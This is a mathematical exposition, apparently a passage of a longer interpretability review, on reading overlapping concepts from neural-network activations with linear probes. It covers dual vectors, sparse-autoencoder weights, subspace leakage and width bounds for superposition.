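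The rank also determines how much error must remain. Because M has rank at most d, there are at least m − d mutually perpendicular patterns of concept values v for which Mv = 0. All the readings are zero for such a pattern, so the error is the whole pattern. Each one of length 1 therefore adds at least 1 to the sum of the squared entries of M − I. If the concepts are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, and there is no noise, it follows that

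total squared error ≥ (m − d) × the variance of one concept

Shi and colleagues derive this limit from the best low-rank approximation of the identity matrix, and show that the best linear readings reach it whenever the directions span all d dimensions. For matched readings, the Welch argument about the sum of squared cosines gives a total of at least m(m − d)/d, which is m/d times the limit.

In an example with three concept directions at 120 degrees in a plane, the matched probe a_1 reads concept 1 as z_1 − z_2/2 − z_3/2. Its squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 in units of the concept variance, or 1.5 summed over all three concepts. The best linear probe, b_1 = (2/3)a_1, reads concept 1 as (2/3)z_1 − (1/3)z_2 − (1/3)z_3. Each coefficient is off by 1/3, so the squared error is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or 1 summed over all three concepts.

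The best probe in this example points in the same direction as the matched probe but is shorter. It leaks less because it responds less to everything, including its own concept, so the ratio of signal to leakage stays the same. The same is true of every arrangement that attains the minimum total squared overlap, where the best linear probe is d/m times the matched probe. The factor of m/d between the two totals therefore comes entirely from this scaling, which does not help a detector with an adjustable cut-off.

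For 100,000 concepts with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best linear probes improve only slightly on rescaled matched probes. After the best rescaling, the matched readings account for 3.93 percent of a concept's variance, as the capacity score of 0.039 implies. The best linear readings account for 4.10 percent on average, since their shares across all concepts add up to exactly d, the number of dimensions. There is therefore little reason to look for a better linear probe when all concepts are equally strong and overlap at random. A better probe can help when the overlaps or strengths are uneven, as when a few dominant concepts lie close to the target.

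The limit of m − d also assumes that the concepts vary independently. Suppose the three directions at 120 degrees stand for French, German and Italian, and every text is in exactly one of these languages. The probe (2/3)a_1 then gives 2/3 for French and −1/3 for the other two. Adding a constant of 1/3 changes these values to exactly 1 and 0, so linear readings can recover three concepts from two dimensions without error. This is consistent with the rank argument because any two of the three values determine the third.

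*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes how a network can exploit this during training, when it also learns the directions. A linear network that has to compress correlated features does best by keeping their principal components, the main patterns in how they vary together. The overlap between the features then reinforces the signal. Small networks with a nonlinear output learned similar arrangements when they had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

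### Orthogonalising one vector at a time

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation is a common way to separate overlapping vectors. It keeps the first vector, removes from the second its component along the first, removes from the third its components along the first two, and so on. The resulting vectors are at right angles to one another, but using them as probes does not necessarily eliminate leakage. Leakage depends on the angle between a probe and the original feature directions, which the network still uses.

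Each Gram–Schmidt vector is at right angles to the original directions that come earlier in the order, and generally not to those that come later. Take three directions with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, and rescale each Gram–Schmidt vector so that it gives 1 on its own concept:

| Probe | Response to concept 1 | Response to concept 2 | Response to concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
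| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first probe is the matched reading, with all its leakage, and the last is a dual vector. Reversing the order would move that leakage to concept 3, even though the three directions are symmetric. The dual vectors do not depend on the order. In this example, the first dual vector is 1.5a_1 − 0.5a_2 − 0.5a_3, and each dual vector raises the standard deviation of the noise by 22 percent.

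Treating all the vectors alike does not help much if they must still be perpendicular. After rescaling, each vector in the perpendicular set closest to these three directions has a response of 0.25 to each of the other two concepts, which is half the leakage of the matched readings.

The dependence on order is clear when vectors overlap strongly. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) applied Gram–Schmidt to a language model's highly correlated vectors for twelve policy narratives, on subjects such as climate and geopolitics. The procedure left the first vector unchanged but removed more and more from the later ones, until they no longer represented their narratives interpretably. An alternative method that searches among all sets of perpendicular vectors distorted the vectors less.

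Dual vectors have been tested in practice in steering, where researchers change a model's behaviour by editing its activations. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used directions for traits such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems in Llama 2 7B Chat. The cosine between these two directions was 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees. When the researchers set the activation's position along one direction and then along the other, the second edit partly undid the first. Their solution, which they call orthogonalisation, uses new coordinates that are exactly the readings of the dual vectors. Changing one of these coordinates doesn't affect the other, so the order of the edits no longer matters.

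Interference here means how much one trait's score varied when the setting of the other changed. For strongly overlapping pairs, adding the two steering vectors gave an average variation of 1.51. Setting the traits one after the other gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the one set second, an average of 0.67. The dual coordinates gave 0.83 in either order, so they made the two traits behave alike but did not reduce the overall interference compared with setting the traits one after the other. The dual coordinates exactly remove the overlap between the two listed directions at the layer where the edit happens, so the remaining 0.83 cannot come from that overlap. It presumably arises in later layers, or because the directions capture the traits imperfectly.

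### Reading concepts whose directions nearly coincide

Dual vectors work because an accurate reading requires b_i·a_j to be small, and this places no direct limit on a_i·a_j. Garg and colleagues push the distinction to its extreme in their Proposition 9. Choose any small error ε and any small number δ. With a dimension d of order k² log m, the same order as for nearly orthogonal directions, there are feature directions and probes with the following properties:

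- Every reading is within ε of the concept value, for every input with at most k active concepts and values between −1 and 1.
- Any two feature directions have a cosine of about 1 − δ or more, so they nearly coincide, and so do any two probes.
- Each probe has a cosine of at most about δ with its own feature direction, so the two are almost at right angles.

The construction starts from nearly orthogonal vectors c_1, …, c_m, a* and b*, all of length 1, and sets

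a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*, with λ = √(1/δ − 1)

All the feature directions share a large component along a*, which makes them nearly parallel. The probes share a large component along b*. Since a* and b* are almost perpendicular, the shared components contribute little to b_i·a_j, which is close to c_i·c_j.

An example with two concepts in four dimensions shows this. Let a_1 = (1, 0, 3, 0), a_2 = (0, 1, 3, 0), b_1 = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b_2 = (0, 1, 0, 3). The two feature directions have a cosine of 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees), and each probe is 84 degrees from its own feature direction. Yet b_1·a_1 = 1 and b_1·a_2 = 0, and likewise for b_2, so both readings are exact. The same construction works for any number of concepts. It adds only two dimensions, one for a* and one for b*, and the leakage is exactly what the vectors c_i would have produced on their own.

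Noise makes this arrangement much less attractive. No feature has any component along b*, so the shared component of the probes adds only noise to the readings. In the four-dimensional example, each probe has a length of 3.2, while the shortest vector that gives the same exact readings has a length of 0.73. Proposition 9 assumes no noise, so it shows that the arrangement is possible but gives no reason to expect a trained network to use it.

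Proposition 11 shows how limits on length bring back the familiar picture. Suppose that no feature vector or probe is longer than γ and that all readings are within ε, as before. A concept that is present alone with a value of 1 must give a reading above 1 − ε, so b_i·a_i > 1 − ε. Dividing by the two lengths gives

cosine between a_i and b_i ≥ (1 − ε)/γ²

Each probe must therefore lie fairly close to its own feature direction, and it must be nearly perpendicular to every other feature direction. Two different feature directions then cannot be close to each other. The proof gives

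cosine between a_i and a_j ≤ εγ²/(1 − ε)² + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴)

and the same limit holds for two probes. If γ is 1 and ε shrinks to zero, probe and feature direction coincide and different features become perpendicular.

The bound approaches this limit slowly as the error shrinks. With γ = 1, it guarantees only that two feature directions are at least 56 degrees apart when the error is 0.1, and at least 81 degrees apart when the error is 0.01. The bound also loosens quickly as the vectors get longer. With γ = 2 and almost no error, the cosine between two feature directions could be as high as 0.97.

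Limiting a probe's length limits the noise in its reading. If the concept direction a_i has length 1 and the probe b_i satisfies b_i·a_i = 1, the probe's length is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between them. A probe tilted 60 degrees away from a_i, for whatever reason, therefore has twice the noise of one that points along a_i. Nearly orthogonal concept directions are preferable when noise is a problem, but accurate linear readings do not by themselves show that a network's directions are nearly orthogonal.

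### Encoder and decoder weights in sparse autoencoders

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder weights act as probe vectors and the decoder weights as feature directions. To compute a feature's value, the encoder takes the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's encoder weights, adds a constant and suppresses small results. The decoder multiplies each value by the feature's decoder vector and adds up the products to rebuild the activation. Garg and colleagues note that people have been confused about which set of weights holds the "true" feature vectors, and answer that a feature is stored along one direction and read with another.

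The two sets differ considerably in practice. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared them feature by feature in published autoencoders. For the language model Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine was about 0.8 in most layers (an angle of about 37 degrees) and about 0.55 in early layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below the Gemma values. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports angles of 24 to 50 degrees.

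These angles alone do not show that the encoders are tilting away from leakage, since a badly trained encoder would also be tilted. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, looked at the relevant products directly. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, about 40 of them active at a time, on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. In some versions they tied the encoder to the decoder, so every reading was matched, and in others they let the two differ.

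When the weights were tied, features that were often strongly active together had decoder directions that were nearly orthogonal or slightly opposed. With separate encoders, the decoder directions of many such pairs overlapped positively, but one feature's encoder barely responded to the other's decoder direction, as would be expected of dual vectors. Interactions between different features, counting both positive and negative ones, amounted to roughly 40 to 50 percent of the energy of the reconstructed activations. Estimating leakage from the decoder directions alone would have greatly overstated it for these pairs.

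The encoders can only approximate dual vectors. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so exact dual vectors for all 16,384 features are impossible. Dual vectors generally exist for the 40 or so features active on a given input, but each set of active features requires different ones, and the encoder has to use the same weights for all inputs. Costa and Tolooshams argue that training pushes the encoder most to separate features that are often and strongly active together, leaving overlap between those that rarely are. Their measurements fit this account but do not show that the encoder's vectors are exactly dual for every set of active features.

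They also trained versions in which the encoder had to keep the decoder's direction but could change its length. Where the average leakage into a feature was positive, the encoder vector became shorter, close to the length their formula predicted. This resembles the shrinking in the least-squares probe. When a vector's direction can't change to avoid the other concepts, shortening it still weakens its response to all concepts.

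## Reading concepts that take up more than one dimension

A single direction can record how strongly a concept is present, but some concepts need more than one dimension. For example, a network could keep December next to January by arranging the months in a circle, which takes two dimensions, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. Categories can need even more dimensions. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding a few given ones, such as a line or a plane through the origin. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) assign a concept with n possible values a subspace of n − 1 dimensions, because n points measured from their common centre span at most that many. A concept that distinguishes twenty languages could therefore take up nineteen dimensions.

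Not every group of dimensions forms a single concept. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. They give latitude and longitude as a possible example of independent parts, and dog breeds with one direction each as an example of parts that are never active together. The leakage arithmetic is the same whether or not the feature is irreducible, since it only requires that the concept adds some vector u from a subspace U to the activation, instead of the z_i a_i that a one-dimensional concept adds.

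### Principal angles

Two lines have one angle between them, but two planes in a high-dimensional space have two. In general, the principal angles between subspaces U and V, with p and q dimensions, come from a repeated search:

1. Find the vector u_1 in U and the vector v_1 in V, both of length 1, that have the smallest angle between them. This angle is θ_1.
2. Repeat the search using only vectors of U at right angles to u_1 and vectors of V at right angles to v_1. This gives u_2, v_2 and θ_2.
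3. Continue until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left.

Each u_i is perpendicular to every v_j other than its partner v_i, so the two subspaces overlap only within these pairs. To compute the principal angles, one forms two matrices, Q_U and Q_V, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of Q_UᵀQ_V, the factors by which this matrix stretches vectors along its main axes.

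Comparing basis vectors pair by pair can miss much of the overlap. If every basis vector of one plane has a cosine of 0.05 with every basis vector of another, the closest vectors in the two planes have a cosine of 0.1. Engels and colleagues show that if all the basis vectors have cosines of at most μ with one another, vectors from two p-dimensional subspaces have a cosine of at most pμ/(1 − pμ), provided pμ is below 1. They use this bound to show that the number of subspaces with cos θ_1 ≤ δ can still grow exponentially with d. But the exponent in their guarantee is proportional to dδ²/p², so it is about a quarter as large for planes as for lines.

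### How much of one subspace leaks into another

Suppose the activation is h = u + v, with u in U and v in V. The simplest reading of U is the orthogonal projection P_U = Q_UQ_Uᵀ, which returns the point of U closest to h:

P_U h = u + P_U v

The error P_U v does not depend on u. To find its length, write v as c_1v_1 + … + c_qv_q, adding further perpendicular vectors if V has more dimensions than U. Projecting v_i onto U gives cos θ_i u_i, and the extra vectors project to zero, so

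‖P_U v‖² = Σ c_i² cos² θ_i ≤ cos² θ_1 ‖v‖²

The error is therefore at most cos θ_1 times the length of v. For two lines, this is the cosine rule for matched readings. If v is equally likely to point in any direction within V, each c_i² averages ‖v‖²/q, and the average fraction of the squared length that leaks is (cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + …)/q. When V has no more dimensions than U, this fraction is the mean of the squared cosines.

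Take two planes with principal angles of 70 and 88 degrees. In four dimensions, U could be the plane of the first two axes and V the plane spanned by (cos 70°, 0, sin 70°, 0) and (0, cos 88°, 0, sin 88°). A vector v of length 1 leaks as follows:

| Direction of v within V | Length of the error | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Along v_1 (worst case) | 0.342 | 0.117 |
| Halfway between v_1 and v_2 | 0.243 | 0.059 |
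| Along v_2 (best case) | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Average over all directions | 0.243 (root mean square) | 0.059 |

If V holds a circular concept, the error traces a flattened ellipse in U as v moves around the circle. Seven equally common days, evenly spaced around the circle, would give exactly the average share of 0.059. If most texts mentioned a day near v_1, the average error would be closer to the worst case.

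Published overlap scores do not all measure this average. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses the mean of the squared cosines, which is 0.059 for these two planes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the mean of the cosines, which is 0.188. Neither score shows that leakage between subspaces of different sizes is greater in one direction than the other. For example, a line inside a ten-dimensional subspace scores 1. Everything on the line leaks into the subspace, but on average only a tenth of the squared length of a vector in the subspace leaks onto the line.

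In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues used sentences that stated a time and a day, and found that the main direction for clock time was 88 degrees from the weekday plane. At that angle, about 0.1 percent of the direction's squared length lies in the plane. They measured 0.2 percent for the variation among hours as a whole. The model did not appear to use this small component. Moving the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane, from late towards early or the reverse, changed it by one to two hours.

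Other context leaks much more into the same plane. Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts that ended in a weekday and found that the readings for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. They then replaced the final day with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each version. The scatter fell to 0.23, so a shift shared by all seven days accounted for nearly seven eighths of the squared scatter. This fits the additive model, in which the context adds the same error P_U v whichever day the text names.

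### Larger probe subspaces pick up more

A random p-dimensional subspace picks up an average share p/d of an unrelated vector's squared length. Each of its p perpendicular unit vectors is a random direction, which picks up 1/d on average, and the shares add up. The following values are for d = 4,096, with the last column assuming 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 that point in independent directions:

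| Dimensions of the probe subspace | Share from one unrelated vector | Typical length of the total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.63 |
| 41 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.0313 | 1.77 |

With 41 dimensions, the leakage is as long as a signal of length 1. The leakage along each direction is no larger than before, so someone who only wants to tell Monday from Tuesday can use one direction and avoid the leakage along the others. But any dimension the concept does not use adds leakage but no signal.

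Overlap scores need a baseline from random subspaces of the same size. The largest cosine between two random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.12, compared with about 0.016 for two random directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* compared its scores with those of 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces. Around layers 16 to 20 in Llama, the subspaces that carried the answers to different tasks overlapped far more than the random pairs did, so size alone cannot explain the overlap in those layers.

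Choosing dimensions by how well they predict the concept can make the probe subspace too large. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language in which "walk" only occurs in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The dimension that identifies the verb then predicts grammatical number perfectly, even though a separate dimension encodes number. Adding the verb dimension to the probe would cause errors on the singular form "walks". To avoid rewarding such correlations, they score a subspace on artificial representations that combine a component inside the subspace with an independently drawn component outside it. By this measure, a single dimension held a large share of the information about number in English verbs.

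### Removing leakage with an oblique projection

If V is known, an oblique projection can remove its leakage. An orthogonal projection onto U discards everything at right angles to U, while the oblique projection onto U along V discards V itself. It returns u exactly from u + v, as long as U and V have no vector in common except zero. With N = I − Q_VQ_Vᵀ, which removes the component in V, the formula is

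E = Q_U (Q_UᵀNQ_U)⁻¹ Q_UᵀN

Applying N removes v but also part of u, and the inverse restores that part of u. For each principal pair (u_i, v_i), E reads the coordinate along u_i with the vector (u_i − cos θ_i v_i)/sin² θ_i, which is the dual vector for two directions at an angle θ_i.

*Beyond consistent reconstructions* (2013), a paper on recovering signals from samples, defines the oblique projection only on sums of a vector from U and a vector from V. An activation also has components outside both U and V. The formula above sets these to zero, which keeps the noise as low as possible.

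As with single directions, the oblique projection multiplies the noise in each coordinate by 1/sin θ_i, and so by at most 1/sin θ_1. *On condition numbers of symmetric and nonsymmetric domain decomposition methods* (2019) gives 1/sin θ_1 as the norm of an oblique projection, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the planes at 70 and 88 degrees, removing the leakage raises the noise by 6 percent in one coordinate and 0.06 percent in the other. That is a small increase for eliminating an error of up to 34 percent of v. The increase is large when θ_1 is small, and *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008) notes that oblique projections can greatly increase noise that lies outside U.

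### Three or more subspaces

When three or more concepts can occur, an activation can be ambiguous even if every pair of subspaces can be separated. In four dimensions, let U be the plane of the first two axes, V the plane of the last two, and W the plane spanned by (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). U and V are at right angles, and W is at 45 degrees to both, so an oblique projection could separate any two of them. But (1, 0, 1, 0), which lies in W, is also the sum of (1, 0, 0, 0) from U and (0, 0, 1, 0) from V. If all three concepts can occur, a probe cannot determine from this activation whether W is active alone or U and V are active together.

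A linear probe can recover u exactly only if U shares no nonzero vector with the combined span of all the other subspaces. To recover every part, this must hold for every subspace, a condition called joint independence. As with single directions, the noise can grow much more than one would expect from the pairwise angles, because it depends on the smallest angle between U and the combined span of the others.

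*Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that researchers should study how all features overlap together, not just in pairs. In its example, the features for a hand game share one subspace and those for a coin share another at right angles to it, so researchers need to check joint independence only within each group.

### A bound on interference between edits

*DSCA* (Das and Jena, 2026) uses nearly perpendicular subspaces to edit a model that processes images and text. It gives each concept its own subspace and corrects the model by adding a vector within that subspace. An edit interferes with another concept if it changes the activation's projection onto that concept's subspace, so overlap between subspaces can cause interference in editing as it can in reading.

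Let the rows of R_i be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of concept i. Suppose that for every pair of concepts the sum of the squared entries of R_iR_jᵀ is at most ε, and that the weighted lengths of all the edits to one activation add up to at most Γ. Each edit then changes the projection onto another concept's subspace by at most √ε times its length, which gives

interference with any one concept ≤ Γ√ε

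The sum of the squared entries of R_iR_jᵀ is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles. The main text of *DSCA* instead uses R_iᵀR_j, whose squared entries sum to the number of dimensions of a subspace whatever the angles, but the proof in the supplement uses the correct form. Replacing √ε with the largest cosine could tighten the bound. For two 128-dimensional subspaces whose principal angles are all equal, √ε is 11 times that cosine.

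The proof also assumes that each edit stays within its subspace, which the method does not guarantee. After computing an edit vector, the method multiplies each entry by a separate factor between 0 and 1. For example, factors of 1 and 0 turn (1, 1) into (1, 0), which points in a different direction.

Das and Jena report an average overlap of about 0.003 over 1,000 edits, using 128-dimensional subspaces. This number is hard to interpret. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, as in the language model inside the system they edited, only 32 such subspaces can be mutually perpendicular, and by the Welch argument 33 would have an average overlap of at least 0.125. In that case, either the system held at most 32 concepts or the reported overlap is on a different scale. The comparison between versions of the method is more informative. Removing the step that makes the subspaces nearly perpendicular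 increased the measured damage to unrelated answers from 0.5 to 2.8.

### Combining sets of features

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, asks what happens to the readings of inactive features when two sets of features are active together. The model assumes that all feature directions have length 1 and are random and independent. If the two sets contribute vectors u and v, a matched reading of an inactive feature has a mean square of

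(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v)/d = ‖u + v‖²/d

Overlap between the two sets matters because it changes the length of their sum. For two vectors of length 1, the mean square is 2/d at right angles, 2.68/d at 70 degrees and 4/d if they are identical.

Zhou derives the left-hand side correctly but replaces the factor 1/d in the last term with the typical cosine between random directions, about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, this makes the term 64 times too large, so a modest negative overlap would give a negative mean square.

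The next step concerns a rectifier, the function in many networks that replaces negative values with zero. Zhou correctly argues that because a rectifier removes negative leakage but keeps positive leakage, its average output is above zero even when the leakage averages zero. Random variation in the overlap lowers this average as long as the mean square stays positive, because the average is a square root function of the overlap and therefore concave. Zhou's proof drops a minus sign in the second derivative, so it wrongly concludes that the function is convex and that random variation raises the average.

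Zhou's main claim is that combinations of features collapse abruptly once the number of active features exceeds a certain fraction of d. Zhou tested this using a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many features as dimensions, trained on activations of the vision-language model Qwen-VL. At that ratio, neither printed version of the threshold formula has a solution. One requires the square root of a negative number, and the other contains a term above 5 in a sum that should equal 1.

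The experiment added features for attributes such as colour and shape, taken from images of simple objects, and measured how much they activated other features. Zhou reports that this leakage rose sharply, and earlier than the formula predicts for random directions. Comparing the results with this formula's curve cannot establish that related features interfere sooner than random ones, though they may well do so.

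## How many concepts can be active before a linear reading fails

Leakage grows with the number of active concepts, so there is a limit to how many can be active before linear readings become unreliable. Garg and colleagues turn this limit into a question about width. Suppose that every concept value lies between −1 and 1, that at most k values differ from zero on any input, and that there is no noise. They ask for the smallest d at which some choice of feature directions and probe vectors gives

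|b_i·h − z_i| < ε

for every concept i and every such input. The directions and probes stay the same for all inputs, including the least favourable ones. Absent concepts count as well, so their probes must read less than ε in absolute value.

Garg and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor that depends on ε, a width of k² log m is enough and a width of (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The number of active concepts, k, therefore affects the required width much more than the total number, m. Doubling k quadruples the sufficient width, while squaring m only doubles it.

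The examples below use m = 100,000 concepts, k = 20 and a tolerance of ε = 0.5, which is just small enough to distinguish an absent concept from one with a value of 1.

### A width that works for every input

The proof that order k² log m is enough uses matched readings, whose leakage is at most k times the coherence. A coherence below ε/k therefore keeps every error below ε. By the Hoeffding argument given earlier, random directions with entries of 1/√d or −1/√d have a coherence below √((4 ln m + 2 ln(1/δ))/d) with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting this limit equal to ε/k and solving for d gives

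d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The failure probability δ is the risk of drawing a bad set of directions. If δ is below 1, at least one possible draw succeeds, so suitable directions exist. After a successful draw, every reading is within the tolerance on every allowed input.

With δ = 0.01, the example needs 3,200 × 27.6, or about 88,000 dimensions. That is only slightly fewer than the 100,000 dimensions that would hold all the concepts at right angles with no leakage. The reduction is much larger when there are many more concepts. A billion concepts would need about 147,000 dimensions.

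The same argument appears in hyperdimensional computing, which stores a set of symbols as the sum of random high-dimensional codewords. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) test whether a symbol belongs to the set by taking the inner product of its codeword with the sum. They show that, with codewords of norm 1 and a cut-off of one half, the test never fails on sets of up to k symbols if the coherence is below 1/(2k), which is the case ε = 0.5.

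Random directions make the proof short, but a designed set can need far fewer dimensions. One standard construction from coding theory uses arithmetic modulo a prime, here 83. Each of the 83² = 6,889 dimensions is labeled with a pair (x, y). Each polynomial q(x) = α + βx + γx² then defines a direction with the entry 1/√83 at the 83 positions (x, q(x)) and zeros elsewhere. There are 83³ = 571,787 such polynomials, and any two of them agree at no more than two values of x. The cosine between any two directions is therefore at most 2/83, and 20 active concepts leak at most 40/83, or about 0.48. So 6,889 dimensions are enough for every input in the example, although there is no obvious reason why training would find such an arrangement.

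### Why every layer needs nearly k² dimensions

A lower bound must hold for every arrangement of feature directions and every choice of probes. It cannot rely on the angles between the directions, because accurate readings are possible even when the directions nearly coincide. Garg and colleagues therefore work with the responses b_i·a_j.

A probe's response to another concept counts as large here if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. A probe that meets the tolerance cannot have 2k large responses, because at least k of them would have the same sign, and an input containing just those k concepts, each with a value of 1, would shift the reading by more than ε. This argument uses no negative values, so it holds even when concepts can only be absent or positively present. If concept values can be negative, even k large responses are too many, because each value can take the sign that makes its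 contribution positive.

We still need to show that if d is small, some probe must have 2k large responses. The table of all responses has rank at most d, and so does any smaller table for a subset of the concepts. Each diagonal entry is above 1 − ε, because a concept that appears alone with a value of 1 must give a reading close to 1. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry leaves the rank unchanged and puts ones on the diagonal.

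Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, proved that a square table with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere cannot have low rank. If the table has n rows and no off-diagonal entry exceeds η in absolute value, where η is between 1/√n and 1/2, its rank is at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)).

The proof starts from the eigenvalue argument behind the Welch bound, which shows that a symmetric table has rank at least n/(1 + (n − 1)η²). For a million rows and η = 0.1, the rank is at least 100. Adding more rows barely raises this bound, because it never exceeds 1/η².

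Alon gets past this ceiling by raising every entry in the table to the same power. The diagonal entries are all 1 and do not change, while the other entries shrink. The rank can grow, but if it was originally R, the table of cubes has rank at most R(R + 1)(R + 2)/6. In the example, cubing reduces the off-diagonal entries to at most 0.001, and the eigenvalue argument then shows that the cubed table has rank at least 500,000. If the original rank were 143, the cubed table's rank would be at most 497,640, so the original rank must be at least 144. For larger tables, higher powers raise the bound further, which produces the factor log n.

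By itself, this theorem guarantees only one large response in the whole table. Garg and colleagues obtain many by applying it to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) concepts. If d is too small, each group contains two concepts where the probe for at least one has a large response to the other. If we draw a graph with a point for every concept and a line between any two that interfere in this way, every group of r points contains at least one line.

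Turán's theorem from graph theory gives the smallest number of lines for which this is possible. The graph with the fewest lines divides the points into r − 1 clusters of nearly equal size and joins all pairs within each cluster. Here a cluster has about 4k + 1 points, so each point has about 4k lines. Each line represents a large response from the probe at one or both of its ends. The probes therefore have at least 2k large responses on average, so some probe has at least 2k, which is the contradiction. Substituting r and η = ε/(k(1 − ε)) into Alon's bound gives the necessary width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

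The theorem doesn't provide a number for the example. Its constant is unspecified, and the theorem requires m to be larger than 5k³/ε², which is 160,000 here. Shi and colleagues state it for tolerances below one half, for k up to order log m and for sufficiently large m.

A simpler calculation gives a numerical lower bound on the width. The rank of a table is at least the square of its trace divided by the sum of its squared entries. With ε = 0.5 and the rows rescaled, the 20 largest responses in a row to other concepts add up to less than 1 in absolute value, and each of the rest is below 1/20. The squares in a row, including the diagonal, therefore add up to less than 1 + 1 + 100,000/400 = 252, so the rank is at least 100,000/252, or 397. The smallest width that works for every input in the example is between 397 and 6,889.

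### A much smaller width for one set of active concepts

Few inputs contain exactly the 20 concepts that would most disturb a given probe. Vompa considers a set of active concepts fixed in advance, with values between −1 and 1, and draws all m directions uniformly at random from the vectors of length 1, independently of the set and the values. Without noise, all m matched readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

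d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

This is of order k log m for fixed ε and δ, so the width grows in proportion to k instead of its square.

The proof bounds the probability of a large sum. For a given target direction a_i, the cosines cos θ_ij with the active concepts are independent, and their even moments are no larger than those of a normal variable with mean zero and variance 1/d. It follows that the average of exp(λ cos θ_ij) is at most exp(λ²/(2d)) for every λ. The leakage is a sum of at most k terms z_j cos θ_ij, so the average of exp(λ × leakage) is at most exp(λ²k/(2d)). Markov's inequality then gives

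P(|leakage into i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−λε + λ²k/(2d))

The right side is smallest at λ = dε/k, where it equals 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this probability for all m concepts gives at most 2m exp(−dε²/(2k)), and setting that equal to δ gives the formula.

In the example, with δ = 0.01, the formula gives 160 × 16.8, or about 2,700 dimensions. If the width is instead fixed at 4,096 dimensions, with the same m, ε and δ, the guarantee that random directions give for every input covers only 4 active concepts, while Vompa's guarantee covers 30.

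Noise uses up part of the tolerance ε, so Vompa reserves a fraction α of it for noise, which multiplies the required width by 1/(1 − α)². Reserving half would raise the required width from 2,700 dimensions to about 10,800. This fixed split is conservative, because leakage and noise are independent in this model and rarely both reach their limits with the same sign.

Vompa used simulations to test predictions from a sharper version of the bound that treats the leakage as approximately normal. The simulations had 64 to 512 dimensions, 512 to 4,096 concepts and 2 to 24 active concepts, each with a value of 1. Tolerances ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and each combination of settings had 40,000 trials. Vompa compared predicted and observed failure rates wherever there were at least 100 failures, so the lowest rate tested was 0.25 percent.

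The observed failure rate approached the predicted rate as failures became rarer. Directions with random-sign entries showed this pattern, and those with normal and Laplace entries gave similar results. The prediction was less accurate when two equally strong concepts were active, because the same cosine causes both concepts' errors and the bound counts it twice. For the example with 2,690 dimensions, the normal approximation gives a failure rate of about 0.07 percent, well below the guaranteed maximum of 1 percent.

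There is little room to improve the formula for random directions, as a result by Li and colleagues shows. They studied concepts that are either absent or present with a value of 1, with a cut-off of one half. As k and m/k grow, at least one reading almost certainly falls on the wrong side of the cut-off if d is below 8k ln(m − k) by any fixed percentage. Vompa's formula also starts with 8k when ε is 0.5. In the example, the limit of Li and colleagues comes to about 1,840 dimensions, though it is exact only for very large numbers. (A better cut-off can lower it.)

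### Why the two guarantees do not conflict

The two sufficient widths, 88,000 and 2,700, differ by a factor of 33, but they guarantee different things. The larger width prevents bad readings for every active set at once. The smaller one keeps the risk of at least one bad reading at or below 1 percent for each set separately, so up to 1 percent of sets, averaged over draws of the directions, may produce one. Since there are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 concepts from 100,000, an average of up to about 4 × 10⁷⁹ sets may produce a bad reading.

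Someone who knows the directions can easily construct such a set for any target concept by choosing the 20 other concepts whose cosines with it are largest. In 2,690 dimensions, these cosines add up to about 1.46 under the normal approximation. When those 20 concepts are active and the target is absent, the target's probe reads about 1.46, almost three times the tolerance.

Li and colleagues prove that the k² requirement returns for a related task when the active set is chosen to align with one probe, because leakage then grows with k instead of with its square root. Their probes use random directions and a fixed cut-off to detect whether two concepts are both present. When log k is much smaller than log m, a width of order k² log m is necessary and sufficient for these probes to be right on every active set of up to k concepts.

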